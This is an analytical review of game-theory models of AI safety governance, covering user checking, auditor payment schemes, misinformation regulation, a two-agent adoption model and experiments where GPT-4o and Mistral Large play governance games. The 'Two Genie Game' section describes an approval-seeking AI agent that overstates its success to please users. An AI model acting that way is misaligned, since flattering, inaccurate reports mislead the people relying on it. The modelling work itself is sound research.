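Users who cannot rely on a regulator's record or on the media can inspect a product themselves, for example by comparing a chatbot's answers with another source. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues model users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. Each check reduces the user's payoff by m, and trust means checking less often. Instead of regulators, the model has a fixed penalty u, which an unsafe developer incurs in every round in which a user adopts its product.

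Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, argue that this definition suits people and software equally well. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies it to language models by counting how many fewer checks an agent pays for than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

### From equal partners to users and developers

The model builds on the repeated game of Han and colleagues, in which two equal partners can each cooperate or defect. In a game of about 50 rounds, where mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 per round, the most common strategy was to check less once the partner had proved cooperative, as long as each check reduced the checker's payoff by less than about 0.3. When checks reduced it by more, players who always defected took over.

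Bashir and colleagues turn the equal partners into a user and a developer. Users have five strategies:

- **Always adopt**, without ever checking.
- **Never adopt.**
- **Always check.** The user tries the product in the first round, checks it every round, and keeps adopting only while it is safe.
- **Check less after good experience.** The user starts by checking every round. Once safe rounds outnumber unsafe ones by three, the user adopts every time and checks with a probability of 25%.
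- **Check less after bad experience.** The user starts in the same way. Once unsafe rounds outnumber safe ones by three, the user stays away and checks with a probability of 25%.

Developers are either always safe or always unsafe. The next table gives average payoffs per round over ten rounds, calculated with b_U = b_P = 4, c_P = 0.5, u = 0.1 and ε = −0.2.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Unsafe developer's payoff |
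|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 4 − m | −0.08 − m | 0.39 |
| Check less after good experience | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m | 0.39 |
| Check less after bad experience | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m | 0.39 |

A safe developer earns 3.5 from every user except those who never adopt, on whom it loses 0.5. An unsafe developer sells to a checking user only once in ten rounds, so it earns a tenth of 3.9 and the user suffers a tenth of the harm. The factor 0.475 is the average number of checks per round, since three certain checks and a 25% chance of a check in each of the other seven rounds average 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

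### Three stable outcomes

Bashir and colleagues find three states that can be stable in the replicator equation:

- **No adoption, unsafe AI.** This is stable when ε is negative.
- **Wide adoption of unsafe AI.** This is stable when ε is positive and u is below c_P.
- **Wide adoption of safe AI.** This is stable when u is above c_P.

Users never check in either of the two states with wide adoption. When all developers behave alike, users learn nothing new from checking, so those who pay to check earn less than those who adopt without checking. The strategies that represent trust are therefore missing from every stable state. They affect only which state the populations reach and what happens when no state with adoption is stable.

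According to the abstract, safe adoption requires both a penalty greater than the cost of safety and users who can afford to check at least occasionally. But the stability condition includes only the penalty requirement.

Checking cannot replace the penalty when ε is positive. A user who abandons an unsafe but useful product loses its benefits and has also paid for the check, so adopting blindly earns more than any form of checking, whatever developers do. The following examples all use ε = −0.2, where users can gain by finding out whether a product is safe.

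### How much checking keeps developers safe

Suppose that every user is willing to try the product, a share a of them never check, and the rest use one of the three checking strategies. Safe development then pays more when

b_P − c_P > (b_P − u)[a + (1 − a)/r],

where r is the number of rounds. With u = 0.1 and ten rounds, this becomes 3.5 > 3.9(0.1 + 0.9a), which holds until about 89% of users adopt without checking. The remaining 11% protect everyone else, because a developer who cuts corners to save 0.5 per round loses nearly all of its income from them.

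The penalty has little effect on this result. Without it, the limit would be 86% instead of 89%. The number of rounds matters more when it is small. The limit is 79% for two rounds and 90% for a hundred. In a single round, checking has no effect because the developer has already made its sale.

Bashir and colleagues conclude the opposite, that longer relationships make safe development harder to sustain without sufficient penalties, but their own formula contradicts this. Against a checking user, unsafe development has a higher payoff than safe development only if b_P − r(b_P − c_P) is above u. Each extra round lowers this expression by 3.5, and with two rounds it is already −3.

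### How the cost of checking changes the outcome

Users check only when it benefits them. When nearly all developers are safe, users do better to adopt without checking, and when nearly all are unsafe, they do better to stay away. The range in between, where checking is worthwhile, shrinks quickly as checks become more expensive.

| Cost of a check (m) | Share of safe developers at which some form of checking is best for users |
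|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 49% |
| 1 | 16% to 20% |
| Above 1.07 | None |

These calculated ranges help explain what Bashir and colleagues found when they solved the replicator equations with u = 0.1 and equal starting shares of every user strategy. When the checking cost was low, all developers soon became safe. At m = 0.5, the populations cycled. Blind adoption was usually the most common user strategy, and developers went from all safe to all unsafe. At m = 1, blind adoption spread first, then users stopped adopting altogether and safe development collapsed.

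The cycle has the same cause as the one between paid media and blind adoption. Unsafe developers return once fewer than about 11% of users check. Averaged over a cycle, as for the catch reward, the share of safe developers equals the upper end of the range in the table, which is 93% at m = 0.1 and 49% at m = 0.5. This drop supports the paper's case for policies that make AI systems easier to check, such as published audits and standard documentation.

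A moderate increase in the penalty u does not raise these averages, because users respond by checking less. If u rises from 0.1 to 0.4, blind adopters can make up 97% of users instead of 89% before developers turn unsafe. In this model, a penalty slightly below the cost of safety, c_P, therefore achieves little more than a token one. Once u exceeds c_P, even slightly, safe development no longer depends on checks and can become permanent.

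At low m, developers cannot all stay safe permanently either, unless checking is free. At m = 0.1, a blind adopter facing safe developers earns 0.0475 more per round than a user who checks less after good experience. From an even split between those two strategies, blind adopters would take about 43 units of time to pass 89% of users. By then, unsafe developers would be so rare that they would need more time to become common again, so a short simulation can easily miss their return.

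The preprint's list of equilibria leaves out the mixed states that these cycles go around. The preprint rejects three states in which blind adopters coexist with one type of checking user, on the grounds that some shares would be negative or above 100%. For two of them, this is true only when ε is positive. For the third, the formula for the share of checking users is wrong. In the example with u = 0.1, it gives −14%, but the correct share is 11%, because blind adopters make up 89% and the two groups must add up to 100%. With ε = −0.2 and m = 0.1, all three states exist.

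### Checking as a way to start adoption

When u is above c_P and ε is negative, both safe adoption and no adoption are stable, and checking can help the populations reach safe adoption, the better of the two. When u = 1 and users can only adopt blindly or stay away, developers do better by being safe once half of users adopt, and users do better by adopting once a sixth of developers are safe. If the users who try the product also check it, the threshold for developers falls from half of users to about 14%. At u = 1 and m = 0.1, checking less after bad experience is better for users than staying away once 3% of developers are safe.

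Blind adoption takes over afterwards. Perret and colleagues found the same sequence in games between equal partners where the difficulty is coordination rather than a strong temptation to defect. Players who check whether their partner cooperates help establish cooperation. Players who cooperate unconditionally then replace them, because checking reduces a player's payoff.

The state in which no users adopt remains stable even when checking is free. A user has to try a product to find out that it is unsafe, and that one bad round lowers the user's payoff by an average of 0.08 per round over the relationship. If every developer is unsafe, the first users to try a product are therefore worse off than those who don't, although they lose only a tenth as much as users who adopt without checking.

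In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers, the populations can get past this obstacle by chance. Bashir and colleagues found that adding the two strategies that reduce checking raised adoption at all three penalties they compared (0.1, 0.5 and 1). These strategies were the most common when m was below about 0.2. At higher values of m, most users either adopted without checking or did not adopt, depending on the penalty.

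### Developers who change their behaviour

The developers in this model never change their behaviour, which makes trust safer than it would be in practice. Han and colleagues included a player who cooperates as long as the partner checks every round, and defects once the partner checks less often. This player did well when the partner checked too rarely after coming to trust it, or when the stakes were very high and the relationship fairly short. An AI company could do something similar by releasing a careful first version and cutting corners in later updates.

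Adding such a developer to the user–developer game would lower the 89% limit. Suppose the developer is safe for three rounds and unsafe afterwards. A user who checks less after good experience then goes through an average of 3.5 unsafe rounds before noticing. The developer earns 2.40 per round from this user and 3.78 from a blind adopter, compared with 3.50 from either if it stays safe. If all the checking users check less in this way, deception earns more than staying safe once over about 80% of users adopt blindly.

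Whether deception is profitable depends heavily on how often trusting users check in later rounds. If they checked in 25% of those rounds, deceiving them would cost the developer nearly a third of its income. If they checked in fewer than about 3.6%, deceiving them would be profitable even without blind adopters.

The absence of such developers also makes the model too pessimistic about expensive checks. Repeated checks are worth paying for when developers might change, but when a developer never changes, one check after the first round is enough to show whether it is safe. None of the five strategies stops there, and a user who always checks even keeps paying to inspect a product they no longer use. A strategy of checking once and then deciding for good would cost m/10 per round. At m = 1, it would be the best choice whenever between 4% and 86% of developers were safe, instead of the 16%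 to 20% in the table. The collapse at m = 1 is therefore partly due to the choice of strategies in the model.

Checking less can also help when players make mistakes. Perret and colleagues let players defect by accident. Two partners who check every round can end up retaliating against each other over one error, whereas a trusting player often does not notice it. Once errors were possible, trust increased cooperation even in coordination games. This benefit would be smaller between users and developers, because a safe developer does not retaliate when a user stays away for a round.

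These models assume that a check always reveals the truth and costs every user the same. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), a mostly conceptual paper from outside the Teesside collaboration, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. The cost of verifying an answer depends on how well the user understands the subject and AI. People who mainly want to get through a lot of work may take fluent, confident answers as a sign of competence and find the errors late. In the model, late detection would give an unsafe developer more rounds of sales. If a checking user needed five rounds to notice that a developer was unsafe, safe development would pay only while fewer than about 79% of users adopted blindly.

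Hila also expects that users who each save effort by delegating can together weaken the standards everyone relies on, and models this as a prisoner's dilemma. The replicator equations have a similar problem, because each user who stops checking saves money and makes unsafe development slightly more attractive. As a remedy, Hila proposes institutional norms, such as requiring AI outputs to come with evidence that makes them easier to verify. Such a rule would lower m for all users.

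### Users and developers who learn for themselves

Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with Q-learning, in which individuals learn only from their own results. Each agent keeps an estimate of the payoff from each strategy. After a game, it moves its estimate for the strategy it used part of the way towards the payoff it received, and the learning rate sets how far. It usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but with a probability called the exploration rate, it picks one at random.

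The simulations paired 100 users with 100 developers at random in each episode, and Bashir and colleagues averaged the results over repeated runs. The penalty was again 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. With both the learning rate and the exploration rate at 0.05, the outcome depended on m as follows:

- **m = 0.** Developers became safe, and users spread themselves evenly over the four strategies that involve adopting.
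- **m = 1.** Blind adoption increased over time, but enough users kept checking less after good experience to stop developers from turning unsafe.
- **m = 1.5.** Fewer users checked, and more developers became unsafe.
- **m = 2.** Checking soon died out, developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting.

A higher exploration rate made the last result less severe, leaving 56% of developers safe at m = 2. Faster learning had the opposite effect and led to collapse.

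These agents kept developers safe at m = 1, where the replicator equation led to collapse with the same penalty. One reason is that random exploration keeps some users checking. With five strategies, an exploration rate of 5% means that at least 3% of users try some form of checking in each episode. That alone is too few to give safe developers the higher payoff, but an exploration rate above about 19% would be enough even if every other user adopted blindly, however expensive each check was. A high exploration rate also raises the share of safe developers directly, because a developer who picks at random is safe half the time. Some of the 56% is therefore due to chance rather than a response to users.

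Users who learn slowly also keep checking for longer. Consider a user who pays 1 per check and checks less after good experience. With safe developers, this user earns 3.525 per round and could earn 4 by adopting without checking, but can only learn this by trying it. If the user's estimate of that payoff starts at zero, it takes 42 tries to pass 3.525 at a learning rate of 0.05, but only four at a rate of 0.5. The user tries this strategy at random only once in 100 episodes, so 42 tries would take about 4,200 episodes. Fast learners find out sooner that they can earn more by not checking, which is one plausible explanation for the collapse.

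Economists have found a related effect in pricing algorithms. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed that Q-learners can cooperate most of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always gives a higher payoff. When both learners defect, their estimates for defection soon fall. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperation still reflect the earlier period when both cooperated, and they go back to it. The effect disappears when an algorithm updates the estimates for all its actions at the same speed.

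Something similar could happen between users and developers. When developers turn unsafe and users leave, the developers' estimated payoff from unsafe development drops, while their estimate for safe development still reflects the time when products sold well. However, random pairing among 200 agents should weaken the link that Banchio and Mantegazza describe between two particular learners. Safe development also has a higher payoff when over 11% of users check, so the learners' behaviour is not simply an error. Repeating the simulations with equal updating speeds would show how much of the safety depends on outdated estimates.

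The Q-learning results weaken the claim that safe development needs a penalty above its cost. In the replicator equation, only such a penalty makes universal safety stable. Among learners, a much smaller penalty was enough at m = 1 because some users kept checking after it stopped benefiting them. Real users might do the same out of habit, curiosity or professional duty, but a government that relied on them would have to keep m low and hope that they did not learn to stop. A penalty above c_P does not depend on users continuing to check, provided that someone else detects unsafe development and imposes it.

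## Other models with governments, auditors and users

A penalty deters unsafe development only if somebody detects it. Private auditors could do this, and Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay them. The 2024 journal version of their paper calls these private regulators "auditors", the term used here. A "bounty" pays an auditor for catching unsafe companies, much like the catch reward. A "vigilant" incentive pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company.

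### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and no users. Companies compete in pairs in the race described earlier, and one auditor oversees both members of a pair. High-quality auditing costs 1 more than low-quality auditing and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while low-quality auditing never does. Companies see an auditor's quality before they choose how to behave, so a company can behave safely under a high-quality auditor and unsafely under a low-quality one.

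The table gives auditors' payoffs, calculated for a payment of 1.2 under each scheme.

| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If auditors are paid a bounty for each company they catch, a good auditor earns none when companies respond to it, because it has nobody to catch. Under the vigilant scheme, a good auditor keeps its payment and a bad one loses it, so good auditing is more profitable if the payment exceeds its extra cost of 1.

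Bova and colleagues simulated both schemes with a disaster risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, where copying alone leads companies to skip precautions. With the bounty, auditors stayed at low quality and companies stayed unsafe. With the vigilant payment, good auditing and safe development became much more common but did not become permanent. When auditors are good, companies that are always safe earn as much as companies that respond to the auditors, so they can spread by chance. Auditors then gain 1 by cutting quality, and unsafe companies return.

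The bounty in this example is also too small. Even when every company is unsafe, a bounty of 1.2 earns auditors only 0.72 on average, which is less than good auditing costs. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost in that case, but auditors would still earn nothing from it when good auditing leads companies to behave well.

The vigilant scheme depends on the government finding out what auditors missed, which the model assumes it always does. If the government discovers only a share q of these failures, a low-quality auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment must exceed 1/q. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government discovers more than 83% of failures. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must exceed 10. The payment must also outweigh any extra fees that companies offer to lenient auditors. This is a real concern because several US state schemes would typically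 let developers choose and pay their certifiers, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

When payments in the model exceed about 2.8, auditors gain from high quality even if companies stay unsafe regardless, and they then slow down companies whose risk-taking Bova and colleagues count as beneficial. Their basic measure of welfare includes only the companies' payoffs, and by that measure a 50% risk of disaster is worth taking if it makes development four times as fast. The auditing market looks much better when the measure also includes harms to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from faster AI. The basic measure is a poor guide to how much regulation is too much because it leaves out users and the public.

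### Why bounties partly work in one model and fail in another

In Alalawi and colleagues' model, the catch reward kept two thirds of developers behaving safely on average when unsafe AI was still useful, whereas the bounty had almost no effect. The main reason is that the developers do not know which regulator they will meet.

Suppose that the government in their model paid every regulator g and took it back from a lax regulator whenever a user adopted an unsafe product on its watch. The gain from enforcing would be

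−c_R + x(1 − y)(g − v),

exactly as with a catch payment of g. Under random matching, lax regulators are no more likely than enforcing ones to oversee an unsafe developer, so the two schemes create the same incentive.

If each developer knows its regulator and is safe only when that regulator enforces, and every user adopts, the regulator's gain from enforcing is −c_R with the bounty and g − c_R with the vigilant payment. With c_R = 0.5, any vigilant payment above 0.5 sustains enforcement, but no bounty does. Companies normally know who audits them, so the case against relying on bounties is stronger than the catch-reward model suggests.

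### Governments, AI firms and misinformation

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different payoff table, in which firms produce real or false information, users adopt or ignore it, and governments choose whether to regulate. The team is mostly separate from the Teesside collaboration, although one member, Matjaž Perc, also co-wrote *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* with Han and colleagues.

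In the notation used here, with "safe" meaning real information, the payoff differences are:

- Users, adopting minus ignoring: b_U[y + ε(1 − y)]
- Firms, real minus false: x(b_P + L) + z(F + u) − c_P
- Governments, regulating minus not: B + xy·b_R − c_R

L is the damage to a firm's reputation when users adopt false information, F is a reward for honest firms under regulation, and B is what a government gains by regulating, regardless of what firms and users do. The users' difference has the same form as before. The firms' and governments' differences make good outcomes easier to sustain than before, because false information earns a firm nothing even when users adopt it, and a government still has a reason to regulate after every firm has become honest. Part of B represents avoided damage from misinformation, but in the payoff table an inactive government bears that damage even when there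 is no misinformation.

TCC is stable if users benefit from real information, b_P + L + F + u exceeds c_P, and B + b_R exceeds c_R. Li and colleagues' main test uses b_P = L = 3, c_P = 10, B = 11, b_R = 1 and c_R = 9. Their values for users imply an ε of −1. They ran the equations from 64 starting mixes at four settings of the reward and fine. When F + u was 2 or 4, every run ended with false information, active regulation and no adoption. When the sum was 11 or 22, every run reached TCC.

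The starting point appears irrelevant in these runs because they leave out values of F + u between 4 and 10, where the stability conditions allow both outcomes and the starting point matters. At F + u = 7, once governments regulate, firms do better by producing honestly only if more than half of users adopt, and users do better by adopting only if more than half of firms are honest.

The model's conditions allow either regulation or market incentives alone to curb misinformation, contrary to the abstract's conclusion that neither can. If b_P + L exceeds c_P and regulation costs more than it brings in, the stable states include TCD, where users adopt real information without regulation. If F + u exceeds c_P, universal regulation gives honesty a higher payoff than dishonesty, even when no users adopt the information.

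The recommendation to balance rewards against fines also lacks support, because firms respond only to the sum F + u. A fine of 11 with no reward has the same effect as a reward of 11 with no fine. The choice would matter if a government had to fund the reward, but in this model it doesn't. In another example that leads to TCC, F is 10 and a government gains 5 by regulating. If it paid the reward itself, it would lose 5, and TCC would no longer be stable.

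The stability table also has a small error. For the state with false information, regulation and no adoption, it includes b_R as income from regulating, although governments receive b_R only when users adopt real information. The correct condition is that B exceeds c_R, which holds in the simulations.

Safety without regulation is possible mainly because the model assumes that false information earns nothing. If it earned b_P when users adopted it, as an unsafe product does in Alalawi and colleagues' model, firms would be honest without regulation only if L alone exceeded c_P. In the main test, F + u would have to exceed 7 instead of 4 for TCC to be stable. A firm that sells advertising next to its content would probably earn money from false stories, so the changed assumption seems closer to the problem that Li and colleagues describe.

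### Users choosing between two AI agents

In the models so far, safe development and user welfare go together because enforcement targets whatever harms the user. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) drops that assumption. Users choose between an agent that tries to make them feel satisfied and one that audits its own options for harm and may change or refuse a request. Users copy one another by the Fermi rule, and the model has no separate populations of developers or regulators.

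Shared experience connects the users. A user learns how each agent really behaves once enough others use the audited one, and the share required varies from person to person. Let x be the share who use the audited agent and A(x) the share of users who have learned, assuming for simplicity that the same thresholds apply to both agents and that learning is complete. The audited agent's perceived advantage is then

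d + W − 1 − b + (a + b)·A(x).

The unit of measurement is the largest amount by which the approval-seeking agent overstates its success. The audited agent's private usefulness relative to its rival is d, and W is the value users place on the harm the audited agent avoids. New users underrate the audited agent by b, and shared experience reduces the rival's overstatement by a.

In one of Lewis-Sandy's main cases, d = −0.1, W = 1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. If the median user learns when x reaches 30%, the audited agent's calculated advantage starts at −0.4 and, under one of the four threshold distributions that Lewis-Sandy tests, reaches zero at x = 23%. Users tend to drift back to the approval-seeking agent below that share, while the audited agent tends to take over above it.

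Small communities can cross the tipping point by chance, but the wait grows exponentially with size. Size here means the number of independent sources of experience, so a large group that repeats the same stories counts as small. In this example, if the noise in users' comparisons is 0.1, ten more independent users multiply the wait by roughly 240. The model also gives the community a finite stock, so a large community may run out of resources before it switches.

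Adoption does not guarantee welfare, because the audit may weigh harms differently than the community does. Lewis-Sandy imagines a village that asks for honesty above all. The audited agent carefully blocks dishonest requests, so the audit's score improves. But it grants greedy requests, which please the person asking and slowly harm everyone else, and the village becomes worse off.

A harmful audited agent wins only under narrow conditions. In a representative community, its private usefulness must exceed its rival's by at least 0.79 to 0.85 units, depending on which of the four distributions is used. If it is less useful than its rival, a badly aimed audit prevents adoption instead. The case for conditional trust still has a gap, because discerning users can make regulators enforce a standard but cannot ensure that it is the right one if the harm falls on other people or appears years later.

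Lewis-Sandy also argues that a harmful agent cannot be displaced once everyone uses it, because the community's record of harm stops growing. But that record counts only harm from the approval-seeking agent and is not part of the payoff difference. The lock-in comes instead from the winning agent's private usefulness and from imitation, since no users of the other agent are left to copy. A record that covered both agents and influenced users' choices might reverse the lock-in.

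### What the Lean proofs establish

Lewis-Sandy checked much of the mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The proofs establish the formula for the chance that each agent takes over, a set of conditions under which the audited agent is the more likely winner, and a limit on how hard the tipping point is to cross. They also establish that the four threshold distributions have the required properties.

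The main theorem about which agent is favoured has one substantial assumption, that the audited agent's advantages at x and at 1 − x never sum to less than zero. Results checked in Lean show when each of the four distributions satisfies this condition. The theorem about reaching the tipping point in time also assumes that the advantage changes smoothly enough and crosses zero cleanly. The main results do not depend on a third assumption, about the exact scaling of the waiting time.

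Lewis-Sandy's list of verified claims covers adoption but nothing from the analysis of misaligned audits. The proofs are valuable because they rule out algebraic mistakes of the kind found in several of the earlier models. However, they cannot show that people learn from one another as the model assumes, and they do not make the payoffs more realistic.

### Who receives the penalty

The models make different assumptions about regulators' income, users' options and penalties.

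| | Conditional-trust game | Auditor game | Misinformation game | Two-agent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator earn from adoption? | Yes | No | Only from real information, while regulating | No separate regulator |
| What can users do? | Withdraw | No users | Withdraw | Switch agents and share experience |
| Who receives the penalty? | Nobody | Nobody; a caught company has to slow down | Nobody | No penalty |
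| Where do the numbers come from? | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |

None of these models lets users report a violation to a regulator or receive compensation, and both options could change the results.

If regulators kept the fines they imposed, the net catch reward R would be u − v. In the cycle at full adoption, the average share of unsafe developers would then be c_R/(u − v). On average, 50% of developers would be safe with a fine of 1.5, and 97% with a fine of 15. The earlier finding that larger penalties leave average safety unchanged therefore depends on regulators not receiving the money. Letting regulators keep the fines would still amount to paying them a bounty, with the same weakness when developers know their regulator. Bova and colleagues also warn that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations.

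Paying the fine to users would help conditional trust get started. With ε = −0.1, compensation of 1.5 would turn a discerning user's loss of 0.4 on an unsafe product into a gain of 1.1. Discerning users would then gain whenever any regulator enforced, and the 14% threshold would again be enough to reach TCC. This works only if the compensation exceeds the harm to the user.

User reports would matter most for the payment needed to keep auditors vigilant, since they could reveal unsafe companies that an auditor had missed. If reports raised the share of failures that the government discovers from 10% to 50%, this payment would fall from 10 to 2.

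### What survives a change of numbers

A stable safe state in a model is weak evidence about the world when the modellers chose the parameters. In the misinformation model, seven of the eight corners can each be stable for some permitted parameter values. The eighth, with honest firms, no adoption and no regulation, could be stable only if honest production had a negative cost.

*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) provides a benchmark by studying games with random payoffs. With three populations, each corner, a state in which every population uses a single strategy, has a one in eight chance of being stable. Among a million simulated games, 57% had exactly one stable state, 41% had several and 1.3% had none. The outcome therefore often depends on the starting mix of strategies, even without any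 assumptions about trust. The benchmark fits the AI models only loosely, because its players meet in pairs and also interact within their own populations, whereas the penalty in Alalawi and colleagues' model depends on all three groups at once.

Whether one group strengthens or weakens another's motives is more informative than the exact numbers. In the misinformation model, more adoption, honesty or regulation never weakens another group's motive to do its part, so the populations do not cycle as they do under a catch reward.

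In the three models with regulators or auditors, enforcement lasts only if enforcers still gain from it when every developer is behaving well. That gain comes from discerning users in the first model, a payment that the government can take back in the second and a general public benefit in the third. The public benefit is the least convincing, because Li and colleagues assume that a government receives it but don't consider how voters or ministers would notice that regulation had prevented something.

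## Language-model agents as players

In the game models described so far, every player follows a rule that the modellers wrote. Two papers from the Teesside collaboration let language models make the choices instead. Buscemi and colleagues had them play the game between users, developers and regulators, and Balabanova and colleagues added the commentator who informs users. Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. These models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have rerun either game with models from 2026, so the results show only how two older models behaved.

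### How an experiment runs

Both papers use FAIRGAME, open-source software that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) introduced. A researcher supplies a configuration file, which sets the language model, the payoffs, the number of rounds and any personalities, and a prompt template, which describes the game in words and leaves gaps for those details. In each round, the software sends every agent a prompt with its role, its two options and the payoffs for every combination of choices. In a repeated game, the prompt also lists earlier moves. The agents answer separately and exchange no messages. Researchers run the game several times and count how often each combination of choices occurs.

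The prompt that Balabanova and colleagues print for their four-player game begins with a short description of the AI ecosystem and the agent's role. It then lists 16 outcomes with four payoffs each and instructs the model to maximise its rewards and output only its choice.

Buscemi and colleagues test what prompted language models choose, and compare those choices with a prediction about which choices would spread through imitation. The experiments do not simulate evolution, because no agent copies a more successful one and a choice that earns little does not become rarer in the next run. Agents in a ten-round game can react to earlier moves, but agents in a one-round game never learn what they earned.

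One justification given for the comparison is that language models and finite-population simulations are both random, but chance works differently in each. In the simulations, a small payoff advantage compounds as a strategy spreads through 100 individuals. In a language model, chance only affects which answer the model prints, without any compounding.

Frequencies also mean different things in the simulations and in one-round play with language models. In the simulations, a state's frequency is the share of time spent in that state. The language-model agents choose independently, so the frequency of TCC should be the product of the frequencies of the three players' choices. If users trust, developers comply and regulators enforce in 80% of runs each, TCC should occur in about 51% of runs. Even in a game where TCC and NDD are both stable, independent players could not produce each in half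 the runs, because each player would then cooperate half the time and all eight states would be equally common.

Researchers can combine language-model agents with evolutionary selection. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment that used evolutionary game theory to compare aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Aggressive agents did better when run on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A similar experiment with the governance game would show which prompted behaviours survive competition.

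### One round of the governance game

Buscemi and colleagues used the standard payoffs, with enforcement costs (c_R) of 0.5 and 5 and risk factors (ε) of −0.1 and 0.2. They also varied the payment (b_fo) for catching an unsafe developer. They used the same model for all three agents in a game.

With unconditional trust, GPT-4o users mostly refused to adopt AI, except when enforcement was cheap and ε was positive, where TCC was also common at medium catch payments. Developers were a mixture of safe and unsafe, and regulators enforced more often as the catch payment rose. Mistral Large behaved much like GPT-4o when enforcement was cheap, but TCC was its most common outcome when enforcement was expensive.

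Conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting and compliant at both enforcement costs, but it made Mistral Large agents switch to NDD at both. The evolutionary simulations predict TCC when the enforcement cost is low, and almost no adoption when it is high and the catch payment is low. GPT-4o agents therefore matched the prediction at the low cost, and Mistral Large agents matched it at the high cost.

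Some of these choices were mistakes regardless of what the agents expected the others to do. With unconditional trust and ε = 0.2, users always do better by adopting, but GPT-4o users still mostly refused when enforcement was expensive. Mistral Large regulators made a larger mistake in the same setting by enforcing when users adopted and developers were safe. This earned them −1, while being lax would have earned them 4.

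Mistral Large's collapse under conditional trust is easier to defend when enforcement costs are low. NDD and TCC are then both self-sustaining, and agents in a one-round game have no history to help them predict which will occur. Pessimistic agents could therefore end up at NDD without making any arithmetic error.

Buscemi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o regulators enforced more often where more developers were unsafe, and suggest that this could help keep developers in check. But a regulator in a one-round game cannot see what the developer has done. Enforcement and unsafe development must have risen together for another reason, such as the payment for catching unsafe developers, which was in both agents' prompts.

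### Ten rounds

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether repeating the game would increase cooperation, as it often does in other games because players can reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Among GPT-4o agents, developers and regulators cooperated at high levels at first but less over time, while users' trust stayed low throughout. Among Mistral Large agents, trust and cooperation dipped at first and recovered after a few rounds.

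The next table sets the main results side by side.

| Model and length | Unconditional trust | Conditional trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one round | Users mostly refuse, except when c_R = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 | More trust, safe development and enforcement |
| Mistral Large, one round | Similar to GPT-4o when c_R = 0.5, mostly TCC when c_R = 5 | Mostly NDD |
| GPT-4o, ten rounds | Mixed when c_R = 0.5, mostly refusal and unsafe development when c_R = 5 | Mostly refusal |
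| Mistral Large, ten rounds | Mostly TCC | Mostly TCC with some TDD, according to the results section |

The paper's discussion contradicts the last entry. It says both models predict a lack of trust in repeated games with conditional trust, but the results section says Mistral Large agents mostly reached TCC.

The abstract claims more generally that language-model agents tend to be more "pessimistic" than the agents of game theory and that conditional trust may damage the "social pact". One-round play with Mistral Large and ten-round play with GPT-4o support the warning about conditional trust, but one-round play with GPT-4o shows the reverse. The agents were also not always more pessimistic than the theory. With expensive enforcement and unconditional trust, the simulations predict about 1% safe development at low catch payments, while Mistral Large mostly chose TCC.

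The abstract also says that incentives for regulators work when users trust fully. Higher catch payments made GPT-4o regulators enforce more often. But in ten-round games with cheap enforcement, GPT-4o users trusted less as the payment rose, and Mistral Large regulators became more lenient at higher payments when enforcement was expensive. The results support the narrower conclusion that the effects of conditional trust and catch payments depended on the model and the number of rounds.

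### Giving the agents personalities

Buscemi and colleagues then assigned a personality to one agent at a time. A user could be risk-averse or risk-taking, a developer aggressive or cooperative, and a regulator lenient or strict. These games lasted one round and used conditional trust, enforcement that reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly, and ε = −0.1.

Both models now mostly chose NDD. Some trust appeared when users were risk-taking and developers were cooperative, and among GPT-4o agents when the regulator had a personality. Buscemi and colleagues take the closer agreement between the models as a sign that fixing personalities makes results more repeatable.

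GPT-4o was trusting and compliant in this setting without personalities, but its behaviour changed when the regulator was given one. If agents did not know one another's personalities, as in the main experiments, the user and developer received the same prompts as before, and their choices should have stayed the same. In that case, either the new prompts differed in some other way or GPT-4o's choices varied a lot between batches of runs. Repeating the no-personality condition with the new template would show which.

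### Adding a commentator

Balabanova and colleagues ran only one-round games, using both versions of their media model. All four agents were again the same language model.

In both versions, commentators investigated when the reputational benefit of being right, b_I, was high enough. When b_I was zero, a larger penalty for being wrong also encouraged them to investigate. Both effects are in the direction the evolutionary model predicts. GPT-4o commentators investigated more often than Mistral Large ones.

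When commentators investigated developers, most developers acted safely and regulators never enforced, as the evolutionary model predicts. The prediction for regulators is easy to match, though, because in the example prompt, being lax earns the regulator more in all eight combinations of the other players' choices. A language model only has to compare pairs of numbers to find the better option.

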